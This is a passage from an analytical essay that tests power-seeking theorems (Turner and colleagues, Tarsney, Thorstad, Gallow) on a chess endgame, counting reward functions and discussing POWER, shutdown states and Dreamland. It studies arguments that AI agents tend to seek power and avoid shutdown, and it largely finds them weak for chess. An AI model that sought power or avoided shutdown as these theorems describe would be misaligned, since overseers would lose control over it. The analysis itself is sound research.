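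That last point is an example of a general mismatch, which is that the value of a chess position is not a sum over its squares. When White promotes on d8 in the example position, a queen gives checkmate and a bishop gives stalemate. If there were also a black rook on e8, it would shield the king and have legal moves, so the game would continue whichever piece White chose. Having a queen rather than a bishop on d8 is therefore worth the difference between a win and a draw in the original position, but nothing in the position with the rook if all unfinished positions have the same utility. If utility were additive, it would be worth the same in both positions.

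The most interesting failures concern the claim that extra resources never hurt. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that extra resources "can only lead to more freedom of action". This holds in their model because the agent can always keep a resource in its pool, where it has no effect. The general principle needs a similar condition. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, adding options cannot lower the best value an agent can expect, provided that the old options remain available, keep their value and require nothing extra. Adding options need not raise that value either.

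Chess violates the proviso because players must move. If HALT means leaving a square as it is, then HALT on all 64 squares is a pass, which the rules forbid. Usually this does no harm, since having the move is an advantage in most positions. In zugzwang, however, having to move gives a player a worse result than passing would. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on c7, and Black has only a king on c8. If it is White's turn, the game is a draw because White must either abandon the pawn or move the king to c6, which is stalemate. If it is Black's turn, the only legal move is king to b7. White's king then goes to d7 and the pawn promotes, whereas Black would draw by passing. Elkies describes such positions as unusual, and positions in which neither player wants to move as much rarer.

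An extra piece can hurt for a related reason. A king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king, because the defender can easily avoid it, but they sometimes can if the defender also has a pawn. Suppose White has a king on f7 and knights on e7 and f6, and Black has only a king on h8 and is to move. Black is not in check and has no legal move, so the game is drawn by stalemate. If Black also has a pawn on d2, Black must advance it to d1. White's knight then moves from e7 to g6 and gives checkmate, even if Black has promoted the pawn to a queen.

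The pawn therefore turns Black's draw into a loss. It gives Black a new move but removes the stalemate Black needed. Because the options with the pawn do not include all the options without it, the principle about adding options does not apply. Extra material does not harm the defender in general, since five or more pawns usually beat two knights.

Material may still usually help a player who wants to win, but its usefulness depends on facts about chess positions and does not follow from the resource theorems. Tarsney similarly argues that results based on assumptions as specific as separate regions and particular rules for resources give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

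### Checklist of assumptions

| What the model needs | Board alone | Board and machine room | Pieces as resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions that do not affect each other directly | Only one region | Yes | No |
| Utility that adds up across regions | Trivially | Yes | No |
| A region to which the agent is indifferent | No | Yes, the room | No square has a fixed value of its own |
| HALT always available | Yes, as resignation | Yes | No, if HALT on every square means a pass |
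| A cheap lunch | No | Only if the program can act in the room | No |
| New resources that allow a better outcome | No | No, for a perfect player | Sometimes, but extra material can also hurt |
| Which theorems apply | None | None for an ordinary program; Theorem 1 if it can claim processors | None |

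## Testing the power-seeking theorems on chess

The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't involve regions, resources or cheap lunches, so the reasons the resource model fails on a chessboard don't apply to them. They require only a map of which states lead to which, such as the eight-state map of the example position. They compare two actions in the same state by how many reward functions make each one optimal, and under certain conditions the map alone determines the result.

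Turner and colleagues wrote partly in reply to sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, who had argued in 2019 that artificial intelligence never evolved and so never developed a survival instinct. The theorems do not depend on any such instinct, because any tendency they establish comes from the structure of the decision process. A chess agent is a fair test of that claim, since nobody supposes it has instincts.

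### Visit distributions

A *visit distribution* records how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted. If the policy takes the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its visit distribution is

f = e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …,

where e(x) is a list with a 1 for state x and a 0 for every other state. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up the products gives the value of the policy. Two policies with the same visit distribution are therefore equally good for every possible goal.

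In the example position, call the position after Black captures the knight on c6 Q. With γ = 0.9, White's plans have these visit distributions:

| White's plan | Visits to the start | Visits to Q | Visits to the final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f7 | 1 | 0 | 9 (M1) |
| Knight takes b7 | 1 | 0 | 9 (D1) |
| Knight to c6, then promotion | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 (M2, M3, D2 or D3) |

The 9 in the first row is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, since White stays in M1 from the first step onward. Each row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ).

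In the average-reward case, only the long-run share of time in each state matters. Turner and colleagues call a list of these shares a recurrent state distribution. In the example position, each list puts all the time in one of the six final positions, so the detour through Q no longer matters.

### POWER

POWER measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

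R is a reward function, V* is the value of an optimal policy for it, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The discount weights on future steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Calculating this requires a probability distribution over reward functions. The simplest one gives each state an independent reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The largest of n such rewards is n/(n + 1) on average.

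At Q, White can choose among four final positions, so the POWER of Q is 4/5. In a final position, White has no choices left, and POWER is 1/2. Both figures hold at every discount rate, because in both cases White spends all future steps in a single final position. From the start, White can reach six final positions, and POWER approaches 6/7 as γ approaches 1.

An action *seeks POWER* compared with another if it leads to a state with more POWER, or with more POWER on average when chance is involved. By this definition, moving the knight to c6 seeks POWER compared with both of White's other moves.

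The name "POWER" is a little misleading for chess players, since White's POWER is 1/2 after giving checkmate, the same as after being checkmated. Moving the knight to c6 loses a piece and leads to a POWER of 4/5, while taking the pawn on b7 wins material and leads to a POWER of 1/2. POWER also falls throughout the game, from 6/7 to 4/5 to 1/2 if White continues. Turner and colleagues prove that at γ = 1 an agent can't expect any action to increase its POWER, and that staying put, where possible, keeps POWER as high as it can be. Chess players have to move, so a farsighted player who seeks POWER can at best lose it slowly.

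### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Uniform random rewards are convenient, but an agent's goal needn't resemble a draw from them. Early versions of the paper required independent, identically distributed rewards. The 2021 version drops that assumption and instead compares reward functions within an *orbit*. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions made by permuting which states get which rewards.

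Suppose White's goal gives M1 a reward of 1 and the other seven states 0. The orbit of this goal has eight members, one for each state that could have the 1. In the average-reward case, they favour the following moves:

| State with the reward of 1 | Optimal first move |
|---|---|
| M1 | Knight to f7 |
| D1 | Knight takes b7 |
| M2, M3, D2 or D3 | Knight to c6 |
| The start or Q | Any, since White soon leaves these states for good |

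Four members of the orbit favour continuing the game, and one favours the immediate checkmate. For Turner and colleagues, "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first action as favour the second, however strange the rewards. The exact definition also covers uncertainty about the goal. In Thorstad's restatement, one takes any set of beliefs about the agent's rewards that involves finitely many reward functions, and permutes the states in it. The first action must then be more likely to be optimal than the second under at least as many of the permuted sets as those under which it is less likely.

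This removes the dependence on a uniform distribution, but it doesn't determine which member of an orbit a designer would choose. That choice matters a great deal when the goal is to win at chess.

### The average-reward theorem

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run outcomes, A and B. A *contains a copy* of B if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every outcome in B into an outcome in A. If A contains a copy of B, and the outcomes in neither set share no states with those in A or B, then most reward functions favour ending in A over ending in B. Here "most" means at least as many as favour B over A. If A also has an outcome outside the copy that is strictly best for some reward function, the reverse claim is false.

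In the example position, let B contain only M1, and let A contain M2, M3, D2 and D3. Swapping the labels M1 and M2 turns the one outcome in B into an outcome in A, so A contains a copy of B. The only outcome outside the two sets, D1, shares no state with them, so all the conditions hold.

Swapping two rewards shows why the counting works. If a reward function makes M1 the best final position, exchanging the rewards of M1 and M2 makes M2 the best, so White should continue and promote to a queen. Repeating the swap restores the original function, so two different functions can't produce the same result. Each reward function for which immediate checkmate is best is therefore paired with its own function in the same orbit for which continuing is best. Continuing is also best for the functions that make M3, D2 or D3 the best final position, and these aren't in any of the pairs.

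If the eight rewards are all different, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. Each final position is best for 6,720 of them. The knight move to c6 is therefore best for 26,880 members, and each of the other two moves is best for 6,720.

Corollary 6.14 applies the same idea to a single state in which the agent can stay forever, which Turner and colleagues call a 1-cycle. If the agent can also settle in another such state, most reward functions favour ending somewhere other than the first. The agent may still pass through the first state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room without staying there, even though it could. In chess, however, the game can't continue from a final position, so most reward functions also favour never entering it.

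The corollary alone gives no reason to expect long games. In an orbit of eight different rewards, five sixths of the members avoid M1, but the same fraction avoid M2, which White reaches only by continuing. The preference for continuing comes from comparing four final positions with one, as Theorem 6.13 does.

### Tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man

Turner illustrated the result with tic-tac-toe. The agent plays noughts against an opponent with fixed replies. At one point in the game, every move but one leads straight to a final board. The remaining move continues the game, and the agent can still reach five other final boards from there. For a farsighted agent with independent random rewards, that move is optimal for 50% of goals, and each alternative is optimal for 10%.

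These goals are unrelated to getting three in a row, and some assign the highest reward to a board on which the agent has lost. The 50% depends only on how many final boards can follow each move.

Much the same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, in which the player steers a character through a maze and avoids ghosts. If one direction leads straight into a ghost and another leads on through the maze, most reward functions favour staying alive in the average-reward case. Any goal that makes the immediate "game over" screen best can be matched with another that gives the same reward to a screen the agent can reach only by surviving. The goals again needn't resemble the game's score. By the same counting argument, most goals favour completing a level when the levels beyond it contain most of the reachable outcomes. Checkmate differs in the model of a single chess game because nothing comes after it.

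In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (2019), posted under his online name TurnTrout, Turner argues that agents usually stay alive in Pac-Man and prolong tic-tac-toe as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The argument doesn't cover less patient agents.

### Random goals in the example position

With independent uniform rewards and γ near 1, each of the six final positions is equally likely to have the highest reward for White. The knight move to c6 is therefore optimal with probability 4/6, and each move that ends the game is optimal with probability 1/6. Tarsney's kind of model, a finite decision tree with utilities only on final outcomes, gives the same probabilities. It arguably describes a single chess game more naturally, since intermediate positions earn nothing.

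The probabilities at other discount rates take slightly more work. Ending the game at once gives White the same reward at every future step. Continuing gives the reward at Q for one step and the best of the four promotion rewards after that, which averages

Z = (1 − γ)R(Q) + γ max[R(M2), R(M3), R(D2), R(D3)]

per step. Continuing is optimal if Z is higher than the rewards of both M1 and D1. Two independent uniform rewards are both below Z with probability Z², so the answer is the average of Z²:

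P(continuing is optimal) = 1/3 + 2γ/15 + γ²/5.

| γ | Continuing optimal | Each immediate ending optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| 0.9 | 61.5% | 19.2% |
| 0.99 | 66.1% | 16.9% |
| Near 1 | 66.7% | 16.7% |

At γ = 0, White cares only about the next state, and the three moves are equally likely to be optimal. The advantage of continuing grows steadily as γ increases.

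For uniform rewards, continuing is thus ahead at every discount rate above 0. This calculation covers only one distribution, so it does not establish a general theorem about most reward functions at every discount rate.

### Why the result for all discount rates does not apply

Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9 holds for all discount rates, but it requires a stricter symmetry. The visit distributions available after one action must contain a copy of those available after the other. Each action must also be the agent's only way to reach the states that follow it. Most reward functions then favour the action with more options, which also tends to lead to more POWER.

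In an example that Thorstad takes from the paper, an agent enters either a left or a right room and can't come back. Each room has an entrance and two other states, and the agent can move freely between those two. In the right room it can stay in either of them indefinitely, but in the left room it can stay in only one. Every path through the left room has a counterpart of equal length through the right room, which also allows other paths. Going right therefore tends to be optimal at any discount rate.

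When White chooses between ending the game and continuing, neither set of options contains a relabeled copy of the other, because the paths have different lengths. With γ = 0.9, ending the game immediately gives 1 discounted visit to the start and 9 to a final position, while continuing gives 1, 0.9 and 8.1 discounted visits to three different states. Relabeling the states cannot turn 9 visits to one state into 0.9 visits to one and 8.1 to another.

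*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* makes the same distinction. It describes the result about final states as a special case of having strictly more options. In this case, the paths to those states no longer have to match, because the agent is farsighted.

The earlier swap of rewards doesn't always turn a reward function that favours ending the game at once into one that favours continuing. With γ still at 0.9, if M1 has a reward of 1, D1 a reward of 0.95 and every other state 0, White should give checkmate at once. When the rewards of M1 and M2 are exchanged, promoting to a queen leads to the reward of 1, but only after a step at Q that earns nothing, so continuing is worth an average of 0.9 per future step. White does better by taking the pawn, which gives stalemate and a reward of 0.95.

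Some orbits have no majority for continuing. Suppose γ = 0.1, four of the eight states have a reward of 1, and the others have 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. These rewards can be distributed in 1,680 ways. In 544 of them the knight move to f7 is optimal and the move to c6 is not, while in 520 the reverse is true. The difference comes from the 24 cases in which the start, Q, M1 and D1 all have a reward of 1 and the four promotions have the lower rewards. Checkmate on f7 then gives a reward of 1 at every future step, whereas continuing gives 1 for a single step and less from then on.

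Suitable spacing of the four lower rewards produces such an orbit for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. But for any fixed set of eight different rewards, the two-thirds majority in favour of continuing reappears once γ is close enough to 1. How farsighted an agent has to be therefore depends on its goal. An agent with γ = 0.99 may still end the game early if its favourite final position is only slightly better than one it can reach at once.

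Proposition 6.9 can apply to other chess positions. If White had another quiet move that led, after Black's reply, to a position with only two possible promotions, the paths after both quiet moves would be equally long. The set of four promotions would contain a copy of the set of two, so at any discount rate most reward functions would favour the move that leads to four.

### Choices with more POWER that fewer goals favour

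In the example position, the move that leads to the most POWER is also optimal for the most goals. This isn't always the case, and TurnTrout credits Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with pointing out that he had conflated the two properties in his interpretation of an earlier theorem.

He illustrates this with a choice of education. Someone can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career or on to college. If only the careers carry reward and each is equally likely to be the best, then for two thirds of goals it is best to go straight to college, because trade school would only delay the best career. Yet trade school leaves all three careers open. With uniform rewards and γ just below 1, its POWER is about 3/4, against about 2/3 for college.

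Chess has many such detours, because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. A player may reach a position directly, or first make a move that keeps that position available along with a few other possibilities. The slower route has more POWER, but if most of the player's possible goals lie beyond the shared position, a slightly impatient player will usually take the direct route. Assuming that agents with random goals maximize POWER would therefore poorly predict how they play chess.

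Turner and colleagues also give a counterexample for a short-sighted agent. From its starting state, the agent can go up to a state that it can never leave, or go right through two intermediate states to a choice between two final ones. The rewards are independent and tend to be high, with a probability of x² that a reward is below x. The discount rate γ is 0.12. Going right leads to more POWER, but they calculate that going up is optimal with a probability of about 91%.

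That figure appears to be wrong. At γ = 0.12, the first state on the right has 88% of the weight in the comparison, so the outcome depends mostly on which of two similarly distributed rewards is higher. The formula gives about 51%. The example still shows that the choice with less POWER can be optimal more often, but only by a narrow margin. The college example is more convincing because the lower-POWER choice is optimal twice as often as the alternative.

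### The conditions in chess

| What the average-reward result needs | Does chess meet it? |
|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Yes, with the automatic drawing rules |
| An agent that sees the whole state | Yes, if it also receives the counters and the list of earlier positions |
| Fixed rules for what happens next | Only against an opponent whose policy stays the same for every goal |
| Optimal play | Assumed; real programs fall short of it |
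| Farsightedness | Yes, if only the final position counts |
| A larger set of outcomes that contains a copy of the smaller one | Often, if the opponent's replies are predictable and different final positions are separate states |
| No overlap between the compared outcomes and the rest | Yes, for separate final positions that the agent can reach with certainty |

The theorems allow for chance, but a fixed opponent that chooses its replies at random makes the required symmetry much harder to find. If an immediate checkmate is certain and every other plan leads to a mixture of final positions, relabeling positions cannot turn the certain outcome into one of the mixtures. The same problem arises in Pac-Man if a ghost moves randomly.

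Randomness can also reverse the prediction. Suppose that after the knight move to c6, chance picked one of four final positions and left White no further choice. Continuing would be worth only the average of the four rewards, because White couldn't choose the best one. With rewards drawn from a uniform distribution and γ near 1, continuing would be optimal for about 27% of goals, and each immediate ending would be optimal for about 36%.

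The result also depends on how the modeller groups the final positions. If all three checkmates in the example position counted as one state, "won", and all three stalemates as another, "drawn", White could reach either outcome immediately. Continuing would be optimal only if the reward at Q were higher than the rewards for both "won" and "drawn". With uniform rewards, each of White's three moves would be optimal for one third of goals at any γ below 1. The advantage of continuing comes from treating promotion to a queen and promotion to a rook as different outcomes, a distinction that matters to an agent with a random goal but not to one whose only goal is to win.

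### What follows on the board and at the power switch

Under these conditions, the theorems predict that when one move ends the game and another leaves several final positions within the agent's reach, most rewards over final positions favour playing on. For example, suppose a player can either give checkmate at once or continue and choose among 1,000 other final positions. If the rewards are independent and random, checkmate is optimal for only one goal in 1,001, so an agent with a random goal would almost always decline the immediate win.

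The agent would be just as reluctant to be checkmated on the next move, and for the same reason. Both tendencies prolong the game because the agent's favourite final position usually lies further ahead. They don't reflect a preference for long games, since an agent that maximizes average reward is indifferent to how long it takes to reach that position.

The theorems make their clearest predictions just before the game might end and are much less informative about ordinary moves in the middle of a game. After nearly every such move, an enormous number of final positions are still reachable, and many of these can also be reached after other moves. Comparing two moves would require counting the final positions reachable after each against a particular opponent, which is impractical.

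The theorems don't apply to the program's power switch, because the chess model has no state that represents it. Turner and colleagues accept the same point about Pac-Man, saying that optimal policies there clearly "do not seek power in the real world". Their suggestion about real-world power applies only to environments that model the real world.

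## Replacing "most goals" with the goal of winning

The power-seeking theorems compare moves by how many reward functions favour each one. A chess program has only one known reward function, written by its designers. In the example position, the goal of winning gives a reward of 1 to the three checkmates (M1, M2 and M3) and 0 to the three stalemates. The starting position and Q, the position after Black takes the knight, also get 0 because the game is unfinished.

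There are 20 ways to place three 1s on six final positions, and the goal of winning is one of them. They fall into four groups:

| Where the 1s are | Ways | Optimal first move, average reward | Optimal first move, γ between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, D1 and one promotion | 4 | All three moves tie | Either move that ends the game |
| M1 and two promotions | 6 | Knight to f7 or knight to c6 | Knight to f7 |
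| D1 and two promotions | 6 | Knight takes b7 or knight to c6 | Knight takes b7 |
| Three promotions | 4 | Knight to c6 | Knight to c6 |

In the average-reward case, continuing with the knight move to c6 is optimal for all 20 goals. White can reach only two of the six final positions immediately, so at least one of the three 1s must be on a promotion. For 16 of the goals, White can also reach a 1 immediately, which is just as good, so only the four goals in the last row give White a reason to continue.

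Discounting breaks all 16 ties in favour of ending the game, because White then gets the reward one move earlier. Real chess is in the second row, with 1s on M1 and on the promotions to a queen and a rook. A program whose goal is to win therefore gives checkmate at once if it discounts future rewards even slightly. Without discounting, checkmate now and checkmate on the next move are equally good.

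This is consistent with the average-reward theorem, which allows ties. Ten of the 20 goals make c6 optimal but not f7, and none make f7 optimal but not c6. With discounting, f7 is optimal for ten of the goals and c6 for only four.

The full orbit of the winning goal is larger, with 56 members, because it also includes reward functions with 1s on the start or on Q. Continuing regains its majority in this orbit. At any discount rate between 0 and 1, c6 is optimal and f7 is not for 24 members, while the reverse holds for 17. The change comes almost entirely from goals that reward White for passing through Q. Anyone who knows that the designers reward only finished games can rule those goals out, and the majority then switches to immediate checkmate.

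A player who only wants to win does not care how many final positions lie ahead. An immediate checkmate is optimal for this player even if continuing could lead to 1,000 other final positions. The player has a reason to prolong the game only if every ending available now is worse than one it can reach later. If the knight could not go to f7 in the example position, the only immediate ending would be a draw, so White would continue in order to win by promoting.

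### How many endings there are

The majority for continuing also depends on counting six final positions separately. It disappears if the modeller merges them into "win" and "draw". If Q has zero reward and neither result has a negative reward, continuing then never beats the better of the two moves that end the game. It ties with that move under average reward, and under discounting it is worse unless both results are worth 0.

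Merging the states doesn't change the best move for a program whose goal is to win, because the program already treated all three checkmates alike. Only the count of other goals changes. If a prediction about the program depends on that count, it depends on a distinction that makes no difference to the program.

Critics have made a similar complaint about the theorems in general. In a diagram where most goals favour avoiding some state, they say, one could imagine that the state is a million states that look alike, and then most goals would favour going there. Another critic imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, and the critic argues that all states then have equal power. A chess program that receives the complete list of moves is in a similar position to the student, since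 it can distinguish identical final positions reached by different routes.

Turner replies in *MDPs are not subjective* that he used to share this view but now thinks it is wrong. He argues that two facts determine the states: how the agent's designers encode its observations and actions, and how the task responds to those actions. For example, someone might propose that being caught by the red ghost in Pac-Man leads to 5 googolplex different "game over" states. The agent would then have to receive different inputs in those states, and one can check whether it does. Turner accepts that if it did, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

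By this standard, six is the right count of final states for a program that receives the whole board, since a queen on d8 and a rook on d8 are different inputs. A program that received only the result would have two. Turner's reply therefore rules out imaginary states, but it doesn't make the count a good guide to behaviour. The encoding determines which distinctions a goal could depend on, and most of them are irrelevant to winning. Designers choose the encoding, so they could change what "most" goals favour without changing any move the winning program makes.

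### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argued in 2024 that claims about most reward functions can be read in two ways, neither of which is very informative about behaviour. On the internal reading, they describe how a particular agent will choose, but an agent maximises the reward it expects given its own beliefs. A chess program has no uncertainty about its reward. If another agent is unsure, its beliefs already reflect that, and it has no further reason to consider what it would do under a permuted reward.

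On the external reading, the designers or the environment could easily have been different, and the agent would then have had something like a permuted reward function. Thorstad objects that this assumes designers have little control over the result. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make. A theorem that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgement.

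In the June 2026 revision of his paper, Thorstad calls permutations "motivationally inert" and uses himself as an example. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit one.

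The objection is very persuasive for chess. Only two of the 20 goals correspond to a result. These are winning, which places the 1s on the three checkmates, and drawing, which places them on the three stalemates. The other 18 mix checkmates with stalemates. A designer might swap the rewards for wins and draws by mistake, but that would move all three 1s together. It is hard to think of a mistake that would reward only the checkmate with the knight, the checkmate with the rook and the stalemate with the bishop. With discounting, the goals of winning and drawing both favour ending the game at once.

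Defenders can reply that the theorems were meant for cases where the goal is unknown. Turner and colleagues mention someone about to deploy a system without knowing the exact form of its rewards, and someone reasoning about future agents whose details nobody knows yet. They correctly add that their results also hold when the reward function is known. But the results still describe the orbit of that function, and don't establish whether the function itself belongs to the majority.

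They also anticipate part of the objection. They note in a footnote that "most" weights every member of an orbit equally, although designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion, they acknowledge that "we have prior information", because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

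This reply is weak in chess, where the rules define checkmate exactly and a program can recognise it without error. It is stronger for tasks whose goals nobody can define so precisely, and for agents that acquire their goals in training. Thorstad answers that capable agents in those cases will learn values well enough to make the permuted ones unlikely. Chess can't test that claim, because the designers of a chess program write its goal in by hand.

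### Dreamland on the chessboard

Thorstad's other main objection is that the same counting argument can also favour harmless behaviour. The earlier two-room example also includes a single shutdown state, and most reward functions favour the rooms over it. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that could stand for harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour Dreamland at every discount rate.

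The example position can have a Dreamland too. Suppose the program chooses one of ten colours for the border of the finished board, but only after checkmate on f7, and each colour counts as a separate terminal state. White can now reach 15 final states: ten through f7, four through c6 and one by taking on b7. With independent random rewards and γ near 1, checkmate on f7 becomes optimal for two thirds of goals, while continuing with c6 is optimal for only 27%. Choosing a colour takes one step, just as promoting does, so the paths after f7 and c6 are equally long. The stricter theorem therefore also applies, so most reward functions favour f7 over c6 at every discount rate.

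If every ending came in ten colours, the moves would lead to 10, 10 and 40 final states, and the original proportions would return in the average-reward case. A program whose goal is to win, whatever the colour, checkmates on f7 in all of these versions.

Thorstad presents Dreamland as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. They can accept that most agents would go there, but then teaching agents about Dreamland would easily remedy the danger they describe. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If a large network can replace a single shutdown state without much effect on behaviour, we can't infer much about behaviour from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

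Turner's point about encodings doesn't remove the difficulty, because the program would still receive ten different inputs for the ten colours. Goals about border colours are surely much rarer than goals about results, but a defender who says so is making a claim about which goals are likely, and the theorems involve no such claim because they compare all the permutations of a goal. The dilemma is a good reason not to read "most reward functions" as "most agents that people will build", though it doesn't refute the theorems as mathematics.

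### Tarsney's account of power in a game that ends

Tarsney also reasons about agents with unknown goals, but his model suits a single game of chess better because it uses finite decision trees and assigns utilities only to final outcomes. The trees can include chance events. The model has no discounting, so a win is worth the same on any move.

A *random agent* in this model has utilities drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

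- Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is.
- No region of possible utilities has zero probability.
- The agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

If several options are equally good, the agent picks one at random. The conditions are meant to express only ignorance about the agent's goals.

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes). He makes this precise in four ways and proves how each affects a random agent's choice between two situations.

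| Kind of power | Situation A has more power than B if | The random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and others too | is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's range, so A extends them in every direction | is practically certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after some relabelling of the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
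| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after some relabelling of the outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

Suppose A contains every lottery in B and at least one more. The agent's favourite lottery in B is also in A, so A is never worse. For any lottery that only A offers, some utility function ranks it above everything in B, and so do slightly different utility functions. Together these functions have a positive probability, so the agent sometimes strictly prefers A and never strictly prefers B.

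Relabelling weakens the result, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. Option B is a single lottery with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. Option A is a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns B's lottery into one of A's, so A has more power in the sense of permuted inclusion. But B is better for every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and A is better for every agent that prefers 2 to 1. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so A's extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to prefer A.

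In chess against an opponent with fixed replies, neither kind of interiority ever applies. From every situation, White can reach at least one final position with certainty, and a certain outcome is always at the edge of the range of lotteries, however one relabels it. The choice between f7 and c6 is a case of permuted inclusion, since relabelling M1 as M2 turns the one outcome of f7 into one of the four that follow c6. Tarsney's general result therefore implies only that a random agent is at least as likely to continue as to give checkmate. If no two outcomes have equal utility, continuing is better four times out of five in a straight choice between these moves.

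The condition about ties excludes the goal of winning, which gives three of the final positions the same utility. If utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, goals with such ties have probability zero. Tarsney's conditions also allow, but don't require, distributions in which ties are common. In his model, an agent that wants to win is indifferent between f7 and c6 because delay does not reduce its utility.

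### Why power cannot rank every option

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict, for all the distributions he allows, which one a random agent is likelier to choose. His proof compares two ways of influencing a random draw. With the six final positions of the example as outcomes, they work as follows:

- **Veto:** White strikes out one final position, and each of the other five then has a probability of 1/5.
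- **Boost:** White picks one final position, which then has a probability of 3/8, while each of the other five has 1/8.

Whether the veto or the boost is better depends on how many of the six outcomes the agent likes. An agent that likes five of them gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 7/8 from the boost. An agent that likes only one gets 1/5 from the veto and 3/8 from the boost. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions in which almost all agents are of the first type, and others in which almost all are of the second. So neither option is more powerful in a sense that would predict agents' choices under both kinds of distribution.

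If we know the agent's goal, we can work out which action it should choose. An agent that wants to win prefers three of the six final positions. Striking out a stalemate gives it a 3/5 chance of winning, and boosting a checkmate gives it a 5/8 chance, so it should choose the boost.

### Absolute power over the result

Tarsney expects convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no situation is better for it than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. In a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other attractive options, he thinks convergence may predict relatively little.

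The example position is a simple test if the outcomes are a win, a draw and a loss. White can immediately win on f7, draw on b7 or lose by resigning. The rules allow resignation, although the model of legal moves leaves it out. Black can't prevent any of these outcomes, so White has absolute power over the result.

Suppose an agent that never values two results equally can choose between this position, which gives White absolute power, and one in which White can only win. Two thirds of random agents like a draw or a loss best, so they choose the position with absolute power. The rest like a win best, so they are indifferent and toss a coin. On average, five out of six agents therefore choose absolute power. Some would also risk losing to get it. An agent that values a draw at 1, a win at 0.6 and a loss at 0 would accept up to a 40% chance of losing before it reached the position.

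For a program whose goal is to win, a forced win is worth as much as the power to choose any result. The program would not take such a risk, because it would gain only the ability to draw or lose.

Tarsney's account predicts less about what White does after gaining absolute power. With Black's fixed reply, moving the knight to c6 keeps all three results available, since White can still promote to give checkmate or stalemate, or resign. White can also get its favourite result at once, so every random agent finds continuing and its favourite ending equally good, and continues half the time. Chess therefore fits the prediction that agents with random goals will try to gain absolute power, but gives them no reason to keep it.

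Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. In his example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would give way to anyone who suggested a topping. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. Chess players who resist each other cannot share power over the result like this, since Black cannot force a draw if White can force a win. White's power to choose among the four promotions is more like the friends' power, because it depends on Black's willingness to take the knight.

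### Gallow's three biases

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considers an agent with randomly selected desires and finds only three weak biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's present desires, and choices that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. A bias here means only that, with n options, the agent takes the favoured one with a probability above 1/n, which may still be well below a half.

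The bias towards preserving desires doesn't apply within a chess game, because no move changes the program's goal. The bias is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The bias towards later choices does apply, and it favours c6. Gallow distinguishes this bias from one towards acquiring resources or power in any ordinary sense, although the two may overlap in some decisions. They don't overlap here, because c6 gives up the knight.

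Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many things, but trying to become a billionaire would take more time than the money is worth. Similarly, a second queen would be useful to most chess players, but a player who can checkmate immediately has no reason to use a move to get one.

The biases towards less chance and more choice can conflict. In reply to a comment on a draft, Gallow wrote that an early action that allows more choices later has an advantage, because more plans begin with it, but also a disadvantage if it leaves more to chance. Gallow had no general answer about which would outweigh the other.

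In the example position, with independent uniform rewards and γ near 1, continuing was optimal for 67% of goals when White chose the promotion and for 27% when the promotion was random. Suppose instead that a random draw determines only whether White must promote to a major piece (queen or rook) or a minor one (bishop or knight), and White chooses within that pair. Continuing is then optimal for 47% of goals and each immediate ending for 26%, so White's remaining choice outweighs the added randomness.

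## Replacing perfect play with search and training

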